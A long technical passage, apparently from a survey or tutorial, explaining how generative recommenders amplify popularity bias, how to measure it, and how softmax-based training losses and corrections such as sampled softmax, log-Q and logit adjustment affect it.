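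MGU and DGU also depend on the number of groups. If we split the same items into three pairs (A and D, E and F, B and C), MGU falls to 0.13 and DGU to 0.30. If each item is its own group, they fall to 0.07 and 0.26. The recommendations are the same in each case, so MGU values from two studies are comparable only if the studies grouped items in the same way.

Three other measures need no groups. Average recommendation popularity is the mean number of training interactions of the recommended items, counting an item once for each place it fills:

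(70 × 50 + 20 × 20 + 6 × 10 + 4 × 10) / 100 = 40.0

Coverage is the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one list, here four items out of six. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the places are spread. With n items in order from least to most exposed, and xᵢ places for the i-th item, it is:

Gini = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σᵢ xᵢ)

The recommendation counts, from lowest to highest, are 0, 0, 4, 6, 20 and 70. Multiplying them by −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5 respectively and adding the results gives 412, so the Gini coefficient is 412/600, or 0.69. A coefficient of zero means that every item gets the same exposure, and the highest possible value with six items is 0.83.

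| Measure | Log | Recommendations | Equal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A and D | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Average popularity | 31.5 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The recommendations are more concentrated than the log by every measure in the table. But the Gini coefficient and coverage do not depend on which items get the places. If C got 70 places, B 20, E 6 and F 4, with none for A or D, both values would stay the same, although average popularity would drop to 5.0. To check whether the system favours popular items, an auditor also needs GU or average popularity.

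Measuring accuracy by group shows what users lose when some items get too little exposure. Suppose 100 users get one recommendation each, and their next choices follow the same distribution as the log. Even if the system matches recommendations to users as well as possible, it can satisfy all 70 users who want A or D but only 10 of the 30 who want a tail item, because E and F get only 10 recommendations between them. Accuracy can therefore reach 100% for head items but no more than 33% for tail items. Overall accuracy could still be 80%, which would not reveal the gap between the groups.

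### The gap in real systems

In *Echoes in Filter Bubble*, Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested LC-Rec, which trains a large language model to generate semantic IDs, on Amazon reviews of musical instruments. LC-Rec recommended the most popular 20% of items 24,212 times and all the others 560 times. The two counts add up to the number of users in the dataset, so they appear to cover only the top recommendation for each user. Head items received 98% of these recommendations, and the average head item was recommended about 170 times as often as the average tail item.

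These counts do not measure amplification, because head items also had more than their share of the log. MGU helps to separate the two. For LC-Rec's lists of five items it was 0.346, and with only a head and a tail, this equals the head's share of places minus its share of past interactions. No share of places can exceed 1, so head items had at most 65% of past interactions. LC-Rec therefore raised their share by at least 32 percentage points in the top position. (Anyone who reuses the MGU formula printed in the paper should add the absolute values, without which it gives zero for every possible list.)

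In *CRAB*, Chen and colleagues found a seemingly much smaller increase for popular items, about 7% over SASRec. TIGER recommended the rest of the catalogue 4.1% less than SASRec did, and MiniOneRec 3.8% less. These must be relative changes, because in percentage points the gain for popular items would equal the loss for the rest. They imply that popular items received about 36% of SASRec's recommendations and about 39% of the generative systems'.

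The two studies measure different things. The LC-Rec count describes how one system divides its places, whatever the cause. The *CRAB* comparison estimates how much changes when a generative system replaces a conventional one trained on the same data. A conventional recommender might have given head items nearly as many places as LC-Rec did, so switching to it would have helped little. Similarly, a 7% increase over SASRec does not rule out a large bias that both systems share.

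Chen and colleagues also grouped items by how often their tokens appear in the training data. The gap in GU between items with the most common 5% of tokens and items with the rarest 5% was 0.42 for MiniOneRec, 1.8 times as large as for SASRec. The difference between the two kinds of system is therefore about 7% or about 80%, depending on which items are compared. The larger figure is a first sign that tokens shared between items matter, which a later section examines.

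In *Beyond Uniform Token Training*, Chiu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared TIGER's predictions with another baseline, the items that users actually chose next. They sorted items from a newer set of Amazon musical instrument reviews into ten groups by frequency and found that TIGER recommended popular items too often and rare ones too seldom. Because the predictions and choices are for the same moment, a shift in tastes since training cannot explain the gap.

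Together, these studies indicate that the generative systems they tested favour head items more than the data justify, and more than SASRec does. They do not establish a typical size for the effect. All of them used offline data, and a production system may behave differently. In the YouTube result described in the first section, a generative model spread impressions over more videos than its predecessor did.

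### Cut-offs, groups and list length

Studies draw the line between head and tail in different places. Yin and colleagues put the top 20% of items in the head, while Chiu and colleagues use the top 50% of items in the test set when they compare accuracy. In the six-item catalogue, the head's GU is +0.20 whether the head is A alone or A and D. If the head is the top half, it also includes either E or F, which tie with 10 interactions each, and its GU falls to +0.16 with E or +0.14 with F. A wider head includes items that are losing exposure, which makes the bias look smaller.

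The grouping had a much larger effect on LC-Rec's results for musical instruments. For lists of ten, Yin and colleagues report an MGU of 0.338 when items are split into a head and a tail, but 0.108 in a separate analysis with five groups of equal size. Comparing the first figure with another system's five-group result could make LC-Rec look three times as biased as an equally biased system.

Even with the same groups, measures can rank systems differently. Yin and colleagues compared Ghost, a system they designed to protect tail items, with LETTER, an existing generative recommender. In lists of ten, LETTER recommended less popular items, which averaged 152 training interactions against 210 for Ghost. But LETTER's MGU was higher, at 0.144 against 0.096. MGU depends only on how places are divided between head and tail, while average popularity also depends on which head items fill them, and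 a few extremely popular ones can raise it a lot. Average popularity also grows with the size of the log, so it can't be compared across datasets.

The length of the recommendation list can reverse the result of a comparison between recommenders. Jiang and colleagues compared SASRec with BIGRec, which fine-tunes a language model to write an item's title and then finds the closest real titles. They divided items into five groups of equal size. The table shows MGU, where lower is better.

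| Dataset and system | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, SASRec | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| MovieLens, BIGRec | 0.104 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| Steam, SASRec | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Steam, BIGRec | 0.041 | 0.059 | 0.074 | 0.090 |

For films, BIGRec was over four times as biased as SASRec in the top position but less than half as biased in lists of 20. For games, it was more biased at every length, and the gap grew as the lists got longer. Jiang and colleagues attribute the effect of list length to how BIGRec finds real items. The model generates one title, then fills the rest of the list with items that have similar titles, whether or not they are popular. A system that uses semantic IDs fills its list differently, but its audit should also use the number of items that users see.

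### Few hits in the tail

Test sets tend to favor models that recommend popular items. The choices held out for testing have the same long tail as the training data, and users could choose only from items that an earlier system or search had shown them. Overall accuracy is therefore mostly accuracy on popular items. In the musical instrument data, LC-Rec beat Ghost on overall accuracy, with the right item in its top ten in 10.5% of tests against 10.2%. On tail items, LC-Rec succeeded in only 0.4% of tests and Ghost in 1.7%.

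A large relative gain on tail items can also be small in absolute terms. Ghost's tail accuracy was 0.0173, more than 330% higher than LC-Rec's 0.0040. But Ghost still found the right item in only about 17 of every 1,000 tests, compared with 4 for LC-Rec, so a user with niche tastes would notice little difference.

Small counts are also noisy. LETTER scored 0.0044 on the tail, 10% better than LC-Rec. In 10,000 tests, LETTER would get 44 hits and LC-Rec 40, and chance alone would typically move either number by about six. A claim about tail accuracy is much easier to judge if the paper reports the number of hits and the results of repeated training runs.

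A single average for the tail can also hide where accuracy starts to drop. When Yin and colleagues split the catalogue into five equal groups by popularity, LC-Rec's accuracy was only 0.7% in the second most popular group, compared with 2.7% for Ghost. LC-Rec did nearly as badly on items just below the head as on obscure ones. Some of this may be unavoidable, since any model has less to learn from when an item has few interactions, but Ghost's higher score shows that the data allowed better accuracy than LC-Rec achieved.

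### When several items share an ID

Semantic IDs create an evaluation problem that conventional recommenders do not have, because two items with very similar descriptions can get the same ID. Many evaluations count a recommendation as correct if the generated ID matches the ID of the item the user chose, even if other items share it. Zhang, Szymanski and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Evaluation of Semantic-ID Tokenizers for Generative Recommendation*, measured the effect on four datasets with several tokenizers, the programs that assign IDs to items. On Amazon's industrial and scientific products, the tokenizer RK-Means, which clusters residuals much as Spotify's system does, gave 30.5% of items an ID shared with at least one other item. The largest group sharing one ID in any of the datasets was 65 local businesses on Yelp.

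To correct the scores, Zhang and colleagues replace each generated ID with all the items it stands for. If g items share the target's ID and m of them fit within the top K places, the recommendation counts as m/g of a hit. Suppose K is 5 and the target's ID, which stands for three items, comes fourth, after three IDs that belong to one item each. The three items would fill positions 4, 5 and 6, so only two fit, and the score is 2/3 instead of 1.

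On the industrial and scientific products, this correction cut RK-Means' top-ten hit rate from 0.133 to 0.065, so the usual method had roughly doubled it. The usual method inflated scores much less for tokenizers with few shared IDs. LETTER's tokenizer gave only 1.2% of items a shared ID, and its usual score was about 5% too high. Among the four tokenizers that allowed shared IDs, RK-Means ranked first on three datasets by the usual method and last after the correction.

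Zhang and colleagues then gave every item its own ID by changing as few final tokens as possible, and retrained the recommenders. RK-Means now came first on those three datasets by small margins, even with scoring by item rather than by ID. The earlier problem was therefore the shared IDs rather than how RK-Means clusters items. Sharing had inflated its score when scoring was by ID, while reducing its real performance when scoring was by item. Chiu and colleagues instead make IDs unique by reassigning the final token of duplicates at random, so the new token carries no information about the item.

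The correction of m/g assumes that every item with the same ID is equally likely to appear. But some platforms may favor certain items, as Snapchat's system can when it chooses among them by cumulative view time. Suppose A and B shared an ID in the six-item catalogue and the model generated it 70 times. Splitting those places evenly would give each item 35, making B look like one of the most-shown items. If the platform always showed the more popular item, A, then A would get all 70 and B would get none. Exposure counts should therefore come from the items users saw, with the generated IDs recorded separately so that an auditor can tell whether the model or the choice between duplicates left B out.

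## How softmax and cross-entropy write popularity into the scores

Exposure counts can show that a recommender favours popular items, but not which part of it causes this. Training is a good place to start looking, because any model trained on a long-tailed log learns something about popularity. If the model is trained with softmax and cross-entropy, we can derive exactly what it learns about popularity.

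### One training example

Putting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy loss for one example gives:

loss = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z(chosen)

The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit shows how training will change that logit. For the first term, the derivative with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just pᵢ. The second term adds −1 for the chosen item and nothing for the others:

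derivative for the chosen item = pᵢ − 1

derivative for every other item = pᵢ

Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its derivative. This raises the chosen item's logit, by more if the model had given that item a low probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to its item's probability. Pembek, Klenitskiy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Sequential Recommendations with Sparse Prior-Regularized Objective* that each example lowers the logit of every item except the chosen one, since no softmax probability is exactly zero.

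Suppose each item in the six-item catalogue has a single logit and all the logits start at zero, so every item has a probability of 1/6. Training on a user's choice of B raises B's logit by 5/6 of the step size and lowers each of the other five by 1/6 of the step size, and in every update the changes add up to zero.

The same derivation works for semantic IDs, with tokens in place of items. B has the ID (1, 2), so a training example in which B is chosen raises the scores of token 1 at the first position and token 2 at the second, and lowers the scores of the other tokens at each position.

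### Scores without a history

Now suppose the model sees no histories and has to give every user the same probabilities. In one pass through a log of N interactions, users choose item i nᵢ times and something else N − nᵢ times. The total push on its logit is:

nᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − (N − nᵢ)pᵢ = nᵢ − Npᵢ

This is zero when pᵢ = nᵢ/N, so training settles when each item's probability equals its share of the log. Taking logs of the softmax formula then gives the fitted logit:

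zᵢ = log nᵢ + constant

The constant is the same for every item, so it does not affect the probabilities. In the table, it is set so that C's logit is zero.

| Item | Interactions | Total push at the start | Fitted logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | +33.3 | 2.53 |
| D | 20 | +3.3 | 1.61 |
| E | 10 | −6.7 | 0.92 |
| F | 10 | −6.7 | 0.92 |
| B | 6 | −10.7 | 0.41 |
| C | 4 | −12.7 | 0 |

Doubling an item's interactions always adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to its logit. This happens even if the model is not explicitly trained to promote popular items.

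Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, prove a more general version. If a model is flexible enough to treat each kind of history separately, cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies of the choices that followed that kind of history. An item that nobody chose after a given history has no finite best logit, because training keeps lowering its logit. This puts new items at a disadvantage in a model with one logit per item. With semantic IDs, a new item can at least share tokens with older items that users choose.

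### Adding evidence from the history

A real recommender does see histories. Bayes' rule shows how the evidence in a history h combines with popularity:

P(i | h) = P(h | i) × P(i) / P(h)

Here P(i) is the item's share of the log, and P(h | i) is the share of users choosing item i who had history h. P(h) is the same for every item, so after taking logs it becomes part of the constant:

zᵢ(h) = log P(h | i) + log nᵢ + constant

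The ideal logit is therefore the evidence from the history plus the log of the item's popularity. Pembek and colleagues split scores in a similar way and base a correction on that split. The next section covers it along with the other changes to the loss.

Suppose a certain history is five times as common among users who go on to choose B as among users who choose any other item. To account for this evidence, we multiply B's 6 interactions by five, which gives B a weight of 30. The other weights stay the same, at 50 for A, 20 for D, 10 each for E and F, and 4 for C, so the total is 124. A's probability is now 40% and B's is 24%. B's probability has quadrupled, but A still ranks first. To overtake A, B would need a history more than 8.3 times as common among its own users as among other items' users, and C would need one more than 12.5 times as common.

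If the log is a fair record of what people want, this isn't a mistake, since more users with this history do want A than B. But in the first section's example, an earlier system had shown A far more often than B. The difference between their log frequencies splits into one part for how often that system showed each item and another for how often users chose it when they saw it:

log(50/6) = log(500/20) + log(0.10/0.30)

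2.12 = 3.22 − 1.10

If the system had shown both items equally often and the choice rates had stayed the same, B would lead by 1.10.

### From a 40% chance to every place

Recommenders usually show the most probable items instead of sampling items according to their probabilities. If each list has one place, everyone with the history above gets A, so A's 40% probability becomes 100% of the places. This amplifies A's popularity, even though the probabilities are exactly right and no other choice would satisfy more of these users.

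Longer lists spread the places over more items. With three places, A, B and D each get a third, slightly less than A's 40%. C, E and F still get none, although they account for 19% of what these users choose.

How much this matters across all users depends on how much their histories reveal. Suppose there are six kinds of history, one for each item, and each kind is k times as common among users who choose its item as among users who choose any other item. If the model knows every probability exactly and shows each user the top item, the places divide as follows:

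| Strength of evidence (k) | A | D | E and F together | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 82.5% | 17.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 54.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 38.9% | 18.9% | 24.4% | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Share of the log | 50% | 20% | 20% | 6% | 4% |

When users' histories give only weak evidence of what they want, A gets nearly all the recommendations. With stronger evidence, its share can fall below its share of the log, because some people who want A have histories that point to other items. A perfect model can therefore amplify popularity or reduce it. A model that makes poor use of the histories behaves like one of the upper rows, even if the histories contain stronger evidence.

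### Popularity in the length of an embedding

The simplest place to keep log nᵢ is a bias term, a number for each item that the model adds to the score whatever the history. Some recommenders, including SASRec as described in the first section, have no such term, so popularity has to go into the history vector h and the item embeddings e. The inner product of h and e depends on their lengths and the angle θ between them:

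score = ‖h‖ × ‖e‖ × cos θ

For any one user, ‖h‖ is the same for every item, so the ranking depends only on the length of each item's embedding and its angle to the history vector. Suppose item A's embedding has a length of 3 and a cosine of 0.5 with the history vector, while item B's has a length of 1.5 and a cosine of 0.9. If ‖h‖ is 1, A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.35, so A ranks higher even though B matches the history much better.

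In *NISER*, Gupta, Garg and colleagues (2019) argue that softmax cross-entropy encourages popular items to have longer embeddings. If the chosen item already has the highest score, and that score is positive, lengthening its embedding raises its probability even if its direction stays the same. Popular items are the right answer more often, so their embeddings have more opportunities to grow.

Gupta and colleagues found that popular items had much longer embeddings than unpopular ones in SR-GNN, a neural network that treats a browsing session as a graph of clicked items and trains with softmax cross-entropy. The model was also less likely to include the right item in its top 20 when that item was unpopular. Short embeddings may not be the cause of these errors, since the model also has less to learn from when an item has few clicks. Their remedy, which gives every embedding the same length,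 is a better test of cause and is discussed with the other corrections.

Length alone is also a poor substitute for a bias term. Lengthening an item's embedding raises its score for users whose history vectors are less than 90 degrees away from it, but lowers its score for users whose vectors are more than 90 degrees away. To raise popular items' scores for nearly all users, their embeddings must also point partly in a direction that most history vectors share.

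In *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Unbalanced Interactions*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2022) traced how item embeddings change during training on the MovieLens-10M film ratings. They added up the upward pushes each item received when it was the right answer and the downward pushes it received when it was a wrong one. For popular films, the upward pushes were larger in total and almost entirely determined the direction of the overall change, whereas the downward pushes determined it for unpopular films.

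Ren and colleagues used BPR and drew the unchosen item for each comparison uniformly at random, so an obscure film was the unchosen item about as often as a famous one. Full softmax pushes each item's score down in proportion to the item's probability, so it pushes popular items down harder too. The imbalance they measured therefore need not appear in a model trained with full softmax.

### Popularity as the strongest pattern in the scores

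Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, looked for popularity in the scores themselves. Imagine a table of scores with a row for each user and a column for each item. Singular value decomposition writes any such table as a sum of simple layers:

scores = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + σ₃p₃q₃ᵀ + …

In each layer, p holds one weight per user and q holds one weight per item. The layer adds the product of these two weights and the singular value σ to the user's score for that item. The layers run from strongest to weakest. If a table had only one layer and all the user weights were positive, everyone would get the same ranking. Personal taste can change the order of items only through the layers after the first.

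Lin and colleagues trained three models on three datasets and compared the item weights in the first layer with the items' interaction counts. The models were matrix factorisation (MF), which learns a vector for each user and each item, and LightGCN and XSimGCL, which also use the graph of who chose what. The cosine similarity between the weights and the counts was above 0.98 in every case, where 1 means the two are exactly proportional.

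The largest numbers dominate the cosine, so a value this high is less informative about the tail than it looks. In the six-item catalogue, the true counts are 50, 20, 10, 10, 6 and 4. A list with 50 for A, 20 for D and zero for everything else would still have a cosine of 0.96 with them. The result is good evidence that the first layer separates very popular items from the rest, but not that it orders obscure items by popularity.

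The effect on recommendations can be very large. In data from Douban, a Chinese review site, the most popular 20% of items had 86.3% of the interactions. Matrix factorization (MF) gave those items over 99.7% of the recommendation slots, with more than 63% going to the top 0.6% of items.

Lin and colleagues give two reasons why the first layer ends up too strong. One is that each embedding is a short list of d numbers, which limits the table of inner products to at most d layers. When d is small, the model has to drop the weaker layers, which hold differences in taste, and keeps the strongest one. On MovieLens, reducing d made the first layer stronger relative to the others and gave popular films a larger share of recommendations.

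The other reason is that the model learns the first layer faster than the others. The first singular value grew quickly, while the others grew slowly, and many were still far from their final values when training ended. Popularity bias was worst at the beginning and declined during training. Training for longer might therefore help, but it takes more compute and can lead the model to memorise noise in the log.

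Lin and colleagues also proved that popularity must dominate the first layer if the catalogue is skewed enough. If the item at popularity rank g has interactions proportional to g^(−α), and α is above 2, then for a model with sufficient capacity:

cosine ≥ √[(2 − ζ(α)) / ζ(2α)]

where ζ(α) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^α + 1/3^α + …. With α at 3, the guarantee is a cosine of at least 0.89. But the second most popular item would then have only an eighth as many interactions as the first, a much steeper drop than in the six-item log, where D has two fifths as many as A. The guarantee weakens to 0.57 as α approaches 2. For less skewed catalogues, the measurements are more convincing than this formula.

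Lin and colleagues used three losses: mean squared error, BPR and binary cross-entropy, which treats each user-item pair as a separate yes-or-no question. They did not test softmax cross-entropy, or any sequential or generative models, and they leave sequential recommendation to future work.

A softmax model might show a similar pattern. In the formula from Bayes' rule, log nᵢ is the same for every history, so it forms a layer in which all users have equal weight. That layer would follow the log of popularity, which varies much less than popularity itself. Its strength relative to the layers that carry taste would depend on the data and the training.

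The limit on dimensions probably matters less when a generative recommender chooses a single token. The language model that Yin and colleagues used in their main experiments represents each history with 2,048 numbers, and their codebooks have 256 tokens each. At any one position, the table of logits has 256 columns and therefore at most 256 layers, so 2,048 dimensions are enough to represent them all. Slow learning of the weaker layers could still be a problem.

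### Do rare tokens starve?

Yin and colleagues, who built the Ghost recommender, argue that in generative recommenders, cross-entropy causes "gradient starvation", in which tokens found mainly in tail items get almost no updates that raise their scores. A rare token is the wrong answer in nearly every training example, so training keeps moving its embedding away from users' history vectors. The model then gives popular tokens more probability than their true frequencies warrant.

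Their proof starts from the same gradient as above. It then treats the upward pushes on a rare token as zero, because the token is so seldom the right answer, but keeps the downward pushes. The trouble is that the downward pushes are just as small once the model fits the data. Item C, chosen 4 times in 100, shows this if we treat it as a single token with a fitted probability of 0.04:

upward pushes = 4 × (1 − 0.04) = 3.84

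downward pushes = 96 × 0.04 = 3.84

The upward and downward pushes cancel exactly. For A, with a probability of 0.50, both total 25. If C's probability fell to 0.01, the upward pushes would total 3.96 and the downward pushes only 0.96, so training would raise it again.

The argument describes the start of training reasonably well. When all six items have a probability of 1/6, C's upward pushes total 3.33 and its downward pushes total 16, so its logit falls steeply. But it falls because 1/6 is far too high for an item with 4% of the interactions, and it stops falling when C's probability reaches 4%.

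The upward and downward pushes on a token's embedding also cancel when the model takes histories as input. Each push is then a multiple of the history vector, and the pushes sum to zero once training has converged. If the model also has an unpenalised bias term for each token, the mean probability it gives a token over the training examples equals the token's frequency in those examples.

Yin and colleagues then derive a factor γ by which the model exaggerates the odds of a popular token over a rare one. To do so, they assume that training has already ended in a skewed state, which is what the argument was supposed to explain. They then multiply the factor over several tokens, a step that a later section on generation examines. Their experiments also give the idea little support. When they used their remedy for starvation without their new identifiers, the correct tail item appeared in the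 model's top ten in 0.95% of tests, the same rate as for a comparable system without the remedy.

LC-Rec is biased towards head items, even though this explanation for the bias has problems. Cross-entropy amplifies popularity only in combination with some other condition, and the argument so far suggests several. The system may show only the most probable items when users' histories are weak evidence of what they will choose next. The model may have too few dimensions to represent differences in taste, or training may stop before it has learned them. Some systems also replace the full softmax with a comparison against a few sampled items, which changes how much training raises or lowers each item's score, as the next section explains.

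If training stops too early, a model can give item A too low a probability and still recommend it far too often. In the six-item catalogue, a single step of size 0.02 from equal logits gives A a probability of only 31%, compared with its 50% share of the log, and gives C 12% instead of 4%. Yet A already ranks first for everyone, so with one place per list it gets all the exposure.

### Attention to frequent items in the history

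Amplification may also arise earlier in the model, where the transformer processes the user's history. Its attention mechanism scores each token in the history for relevance to the current prediction, then uses softmax to convert the scores into weights that sum to one. Han and colleagues analysed what happens when some tokens occur more often than others.

If all occurrences of a token have the same score, the total attention to tokens a and b follows a simple rule:

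attention to a / attention to b = (count of a / count of b) × exp(score of a − score of b)

When all tokens have equal scores, each token's share of the attention matches its share of the history. If token 1 occurs six times and token 2 occurs four times, token 1 gets 60% of the attention. If training then makes token 1's score just 0.5 higher than token 2's, the ratio of their attention rises from 1.5 to about 2.5, and token 1's share becomes 71%.

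Han and colleagues show that early training can create such a gap. A token's vector moves in a useful direction at a speed proportional to how often the token is the right answer, so the vectors of frequent tokens move further. Softmax then turns the difference in scores into a larger difference in attention. If the frequencies come from all users together, this favours items that are popular across the platform. Frequencies from one user's history instead favour the items that user has chosen most often, which could narrow the recommendations even for someone with niche tastes.

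This result depends on several simplifications. The analysis covers one attention unit, replaces the usual loss with one that directly rewards attention to the correct token, and assumes that the early advantage lasts until training stops. Han and colleagues defend the last assumption by noting that engineers often stop training when the average loss levels off. Rare tokens contribute little to that average, so the model may still be fitting them badly at that point.

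They did not run experiments, and other parts of a full transformer could weaken or strengthen the effect. Extra attention to a frequent token may not make the model more likely to recommend items containing that token, because later layers can learn to compensate. Their proof about observed frequencies supports this, since a sufficiently flexible model that finishes training reproduces the frequencies in each context, however it distributes its attention. The attention account is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about models that stop training too soon.

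### Checking the probabilities before making a list

An auditor can find out whether the bias is already present in the model's probabilities by comparing them with what users chose. The comparison has to use the full set of probabilities, before the system selects the top items or runs beam search:

1. Take a large set of examples and have the model calculate a probability for every item in each one.
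2. Divide the items into popularity groups and add up the probabilities within each group.
3. Average each group's total over all the examples.
4. Compare that average with the group's share of the items users chose in the same examples, and with its share of the places in the final lists.

Suppose A and D account for 70% of choices and 90% of places, as in the previous section. If the model gives them a combined probability of 70% on average, the 20-point gap arose when the system turned probabilities into lists. If it gives them 85%, 15 of the 20 points were already in the probabilities, and the auditor should look at how the model was trained.

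For a semantic-ID model with a small catalogue, the auditor can calculate each item's probability by multiplying its token probabilities. Any probability left over belongs to invalid IDs and should be its own group. With millions of items, checking one token position at a time is easier. In the six-item catalogue, the mean probability of first token 1 should be 0.60. For the second position, the auditor should supply the correct first token, as training does, so that mistakes in the first token do not affect the result.

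It helps to run the test on both training and held-out data. A mismatch in the training data suggests a problem with the loss, the sampling or the stopping point. If the probabilities match only in the training data, the model may have memorised its examples, or users' tastes may have changed.

A model can pass this test and still be poor at telling users apart. A model that ignores histories and always gives A a probability of 0.50 will match the log exactly, then recommend A to everyone. The auditor should therefore also compare the mean probability the model gives to head items for users who chose a head item and for users who chose a tail item. If the two means are nearly equal, the model has learned which items are popular but little about which users want them.

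## Correcting for popularity in the training loss

If an audit shows that the model already assigns too much probability to popular items, engineers can change the loss. The smallest change is to choose which items the loss compares. Larger changes add a popularity term to the scores, replace softmax, give all embeddings a fixed length, or give some examples or tokens more weight. Several of these methods are designed to produce the same scores.

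### Popular items as negatives

Full softmax compares the chosen item with every other item, which is too slow for a catalogue of millions. Sampled softmax compares it with a small random set of other items, called negatives:

loss = −log [exp(z(chosen)) / (exp(z(chosen)) + Σ exp(z(negative)))]

The negatives that take the least compute come from the training batch, the group of examples that the model processes together. Each user's chosen item serves as a negative for the other users in the batch, so the more often an item is a right answer, the more often it is also a negative.

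Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Sampled Softmax Loss for Item Recommendation*, show that this lowers the scores of popular items. Among the items that one user has chosen, the score at which the pushes balance is approximately:

z(i) = constant − log(1 + N × m × Q(i))

N is the number of negatives, m is the number of items the user has chosen, and Q(i) is the chance that a random draw picks item i. When N is large, doubling an item's chance of being a negative lowers its score by about 0.69.

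The previous section found the opposite for full softmax, where doubling an item's interactions raises its logit by 0.69. The difference lies in the negatives. If Q is the distribution they come from, a flexible model trained with sampled softmax settles at:

zᵢ(h) = log P(i | h) − log Q(i) + constant

Uniform negatives leave popularity in the scores because log Q(i) is the same for every item. When negatives come from the batch, Q(i) is the item's share of the logged interactions, which cancels the item's popularity and leaves only the evidence from the user's history.

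Experiments with LightGCN fit this account. Wu and colleagues divided the items into ten groups with equal numbers of interactions. With full softmax, the most popular group contained less than 1% of the items but produced over 35% of the correct recommendations. With negatives from the batch, all ten groups contributed almost equally on Amazon book data, and recall (the share of a user's held-out items that appear in the top 20) rose from 0.049 to 0.059.

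Matrix factorisation did 8% to 31% worse with the same loss than with full softmax across all four datasets. Wu and colleagues trained only on the angle between vectors, so training didn't teach the model how long each vector should be. LightGCN still makes popular items' vectors longer by averaging over the graph, which restores some of the effect of popularity when the system ranks by inner product, but matrix factorisation has no such mechanism.

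Engineers who sample negatives only to save time may not want this side effect. The log-Q correction removes it by subtracting log Q(d) from the score of each negative d during training. In the six-item catalogue, half of all negatives would be A and 6% would be B. The correction multiplies each A's contribution to the sum by 1/0.50 and each B's by 1/0.06, so neither is over-represented on average.

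*Correcting the LogQ Correction* (Khrylchenko, Baikalov et al., 2025) proves that the corrected loss approaches full softmax as the number of negatives grows. With SASRec on the Steam game data, NDCG was 0.039 with uncorrected in-batch negatives, 0.073 with the correction and 0.082 with full softmax. On MovieLens, the uncorrected loss was only slightly worse, with an NDCG of 0.187 compared with 0.194 for both the corrected loss and full softmax.

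The standard correction treats the chosen item as if it had been drawn at random, although it is always present. Khrylchenko and colleagues remove it from the denominator and weight each example by the probability the model gives to all other items. At a music streaming service, 1,000 candidates included 31% of users' next-day listening without any correction, 43% with the standard one and 46% with theirs. They measured accuracy rather than exposure, but the formula implies that the correction brings popularity back. An auditor should therefore check whether systems use it before comparing them.

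### Adding popularity in training and dropping it afterwards

Logit adjustment puts popularity into the training scores explicitly, so the model doesn't have to learn it. If qᵢ is item i's share of the log:

score in training = zᵢ + γ log qᵢ

score for ranking = zᵢ

The setting γ controls the strength of the adjustment. At γ = 0 the loss is ordinary softmax. At γ = 1 the added term accounts for all of an item's popularity, so zᵢ only has to capture the evidence from the history. The log-Q correction subtracts a similar term and has the opposite effect, which can make the sign confusing. Log-Q cancels a distortion from sampling, whereas logit adjustment deliberately introduces one and then drops the term that balanced it.

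In the previous section's example, the user's history was five times as common among users who choose B as among those who choose any other item, and the probabilities were 40% for A and 24% for B. After full logit adjustment, B has a ranking score of ln 5, or 1.61, and every other item has a score of zero. B now ranks first, as it would for any γ above 0.24. But if 100 users with this history each see one item, B would satisfy 24 of them and A would satisfy 40. In a list of two, the other five items tie for second place, so the obscure item C is as likely to get it as A.

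The effect across all users depends on how strong the evidence is. The next table uses the six kinds of history from the previous section, each three times as common among users who choose its item. Each user gets one recommendation. In the ordinary test, users choose items in the same proportions as in the log. In the balanced test, every item is the right answer equally often.

| γ | A's share of places | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, balanced test |
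|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5% | 51% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 52.5% | 46% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 38.5% | 42% | 33% |
| 1 | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

A had 50% of the log, so a γ of 0.4 removes nearly all the amplification but loses 5 correct recommendations in 100. Full adjustment loses 14 and reduces A's share of recommendations to half its share of the log. The same underlying model scores best on the ordinary test with no correction and on the balanced test with the strongest correction.

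Next-click accuracy may be the wrong goal if an earlier system decided what users could click. But logit adjustment does not correct for that system's choices, because it removes all of an item's popularity, including the part that comes from users preferring it. In the earlier example, users chose B three times as often as A per showing. Full adjustment makes the two items equal before the model considers a user's history. Correcting for past showings would put B ahead, but it requires a record of what the earlier system showed.

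### Competing only with plausible items

Under softmax, each training example pushes down every other item in the catalogue. Pembek and colleagues built PR-entmax to limit the push to items that are plausible for the user, with popularity helping to decide which those are. At the sparsity setting they used, the formulas are:

sᵢ = zᵢ + γ log qᵢ

pᵢ = [max(0, (sᵢ/θ − t)/2)]²

The temperature θ scales the scores, and the threshold t is set so that the probabilities sum to one. Items below the threshold get a probability of zero. Cross-entropy takes the logarithm of the chosen item's probability, which is undefined at zero, so Pembek and colleagues use a related loss that keeps cross-entropy's gradient of pᵢ − 1 for the chosen item and pᵢ for the others. As in logit adjustment, ranking uses zᵢ alone.

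For the history that favours B, full logit adjustment gave scores of 1.61 for B and zero for the rest. With θ = 1, adding log popularity back to these scores and applying softmax would give A 40%, B 24%, D 16%, E and F 8% each, and C 3%. The sparse formula gives A 61%, B 28%, D 11% and the other three zero. If the user chose B, training with the sparse formula would lower the scores of A and D but leave those of E, F and C unchanged.

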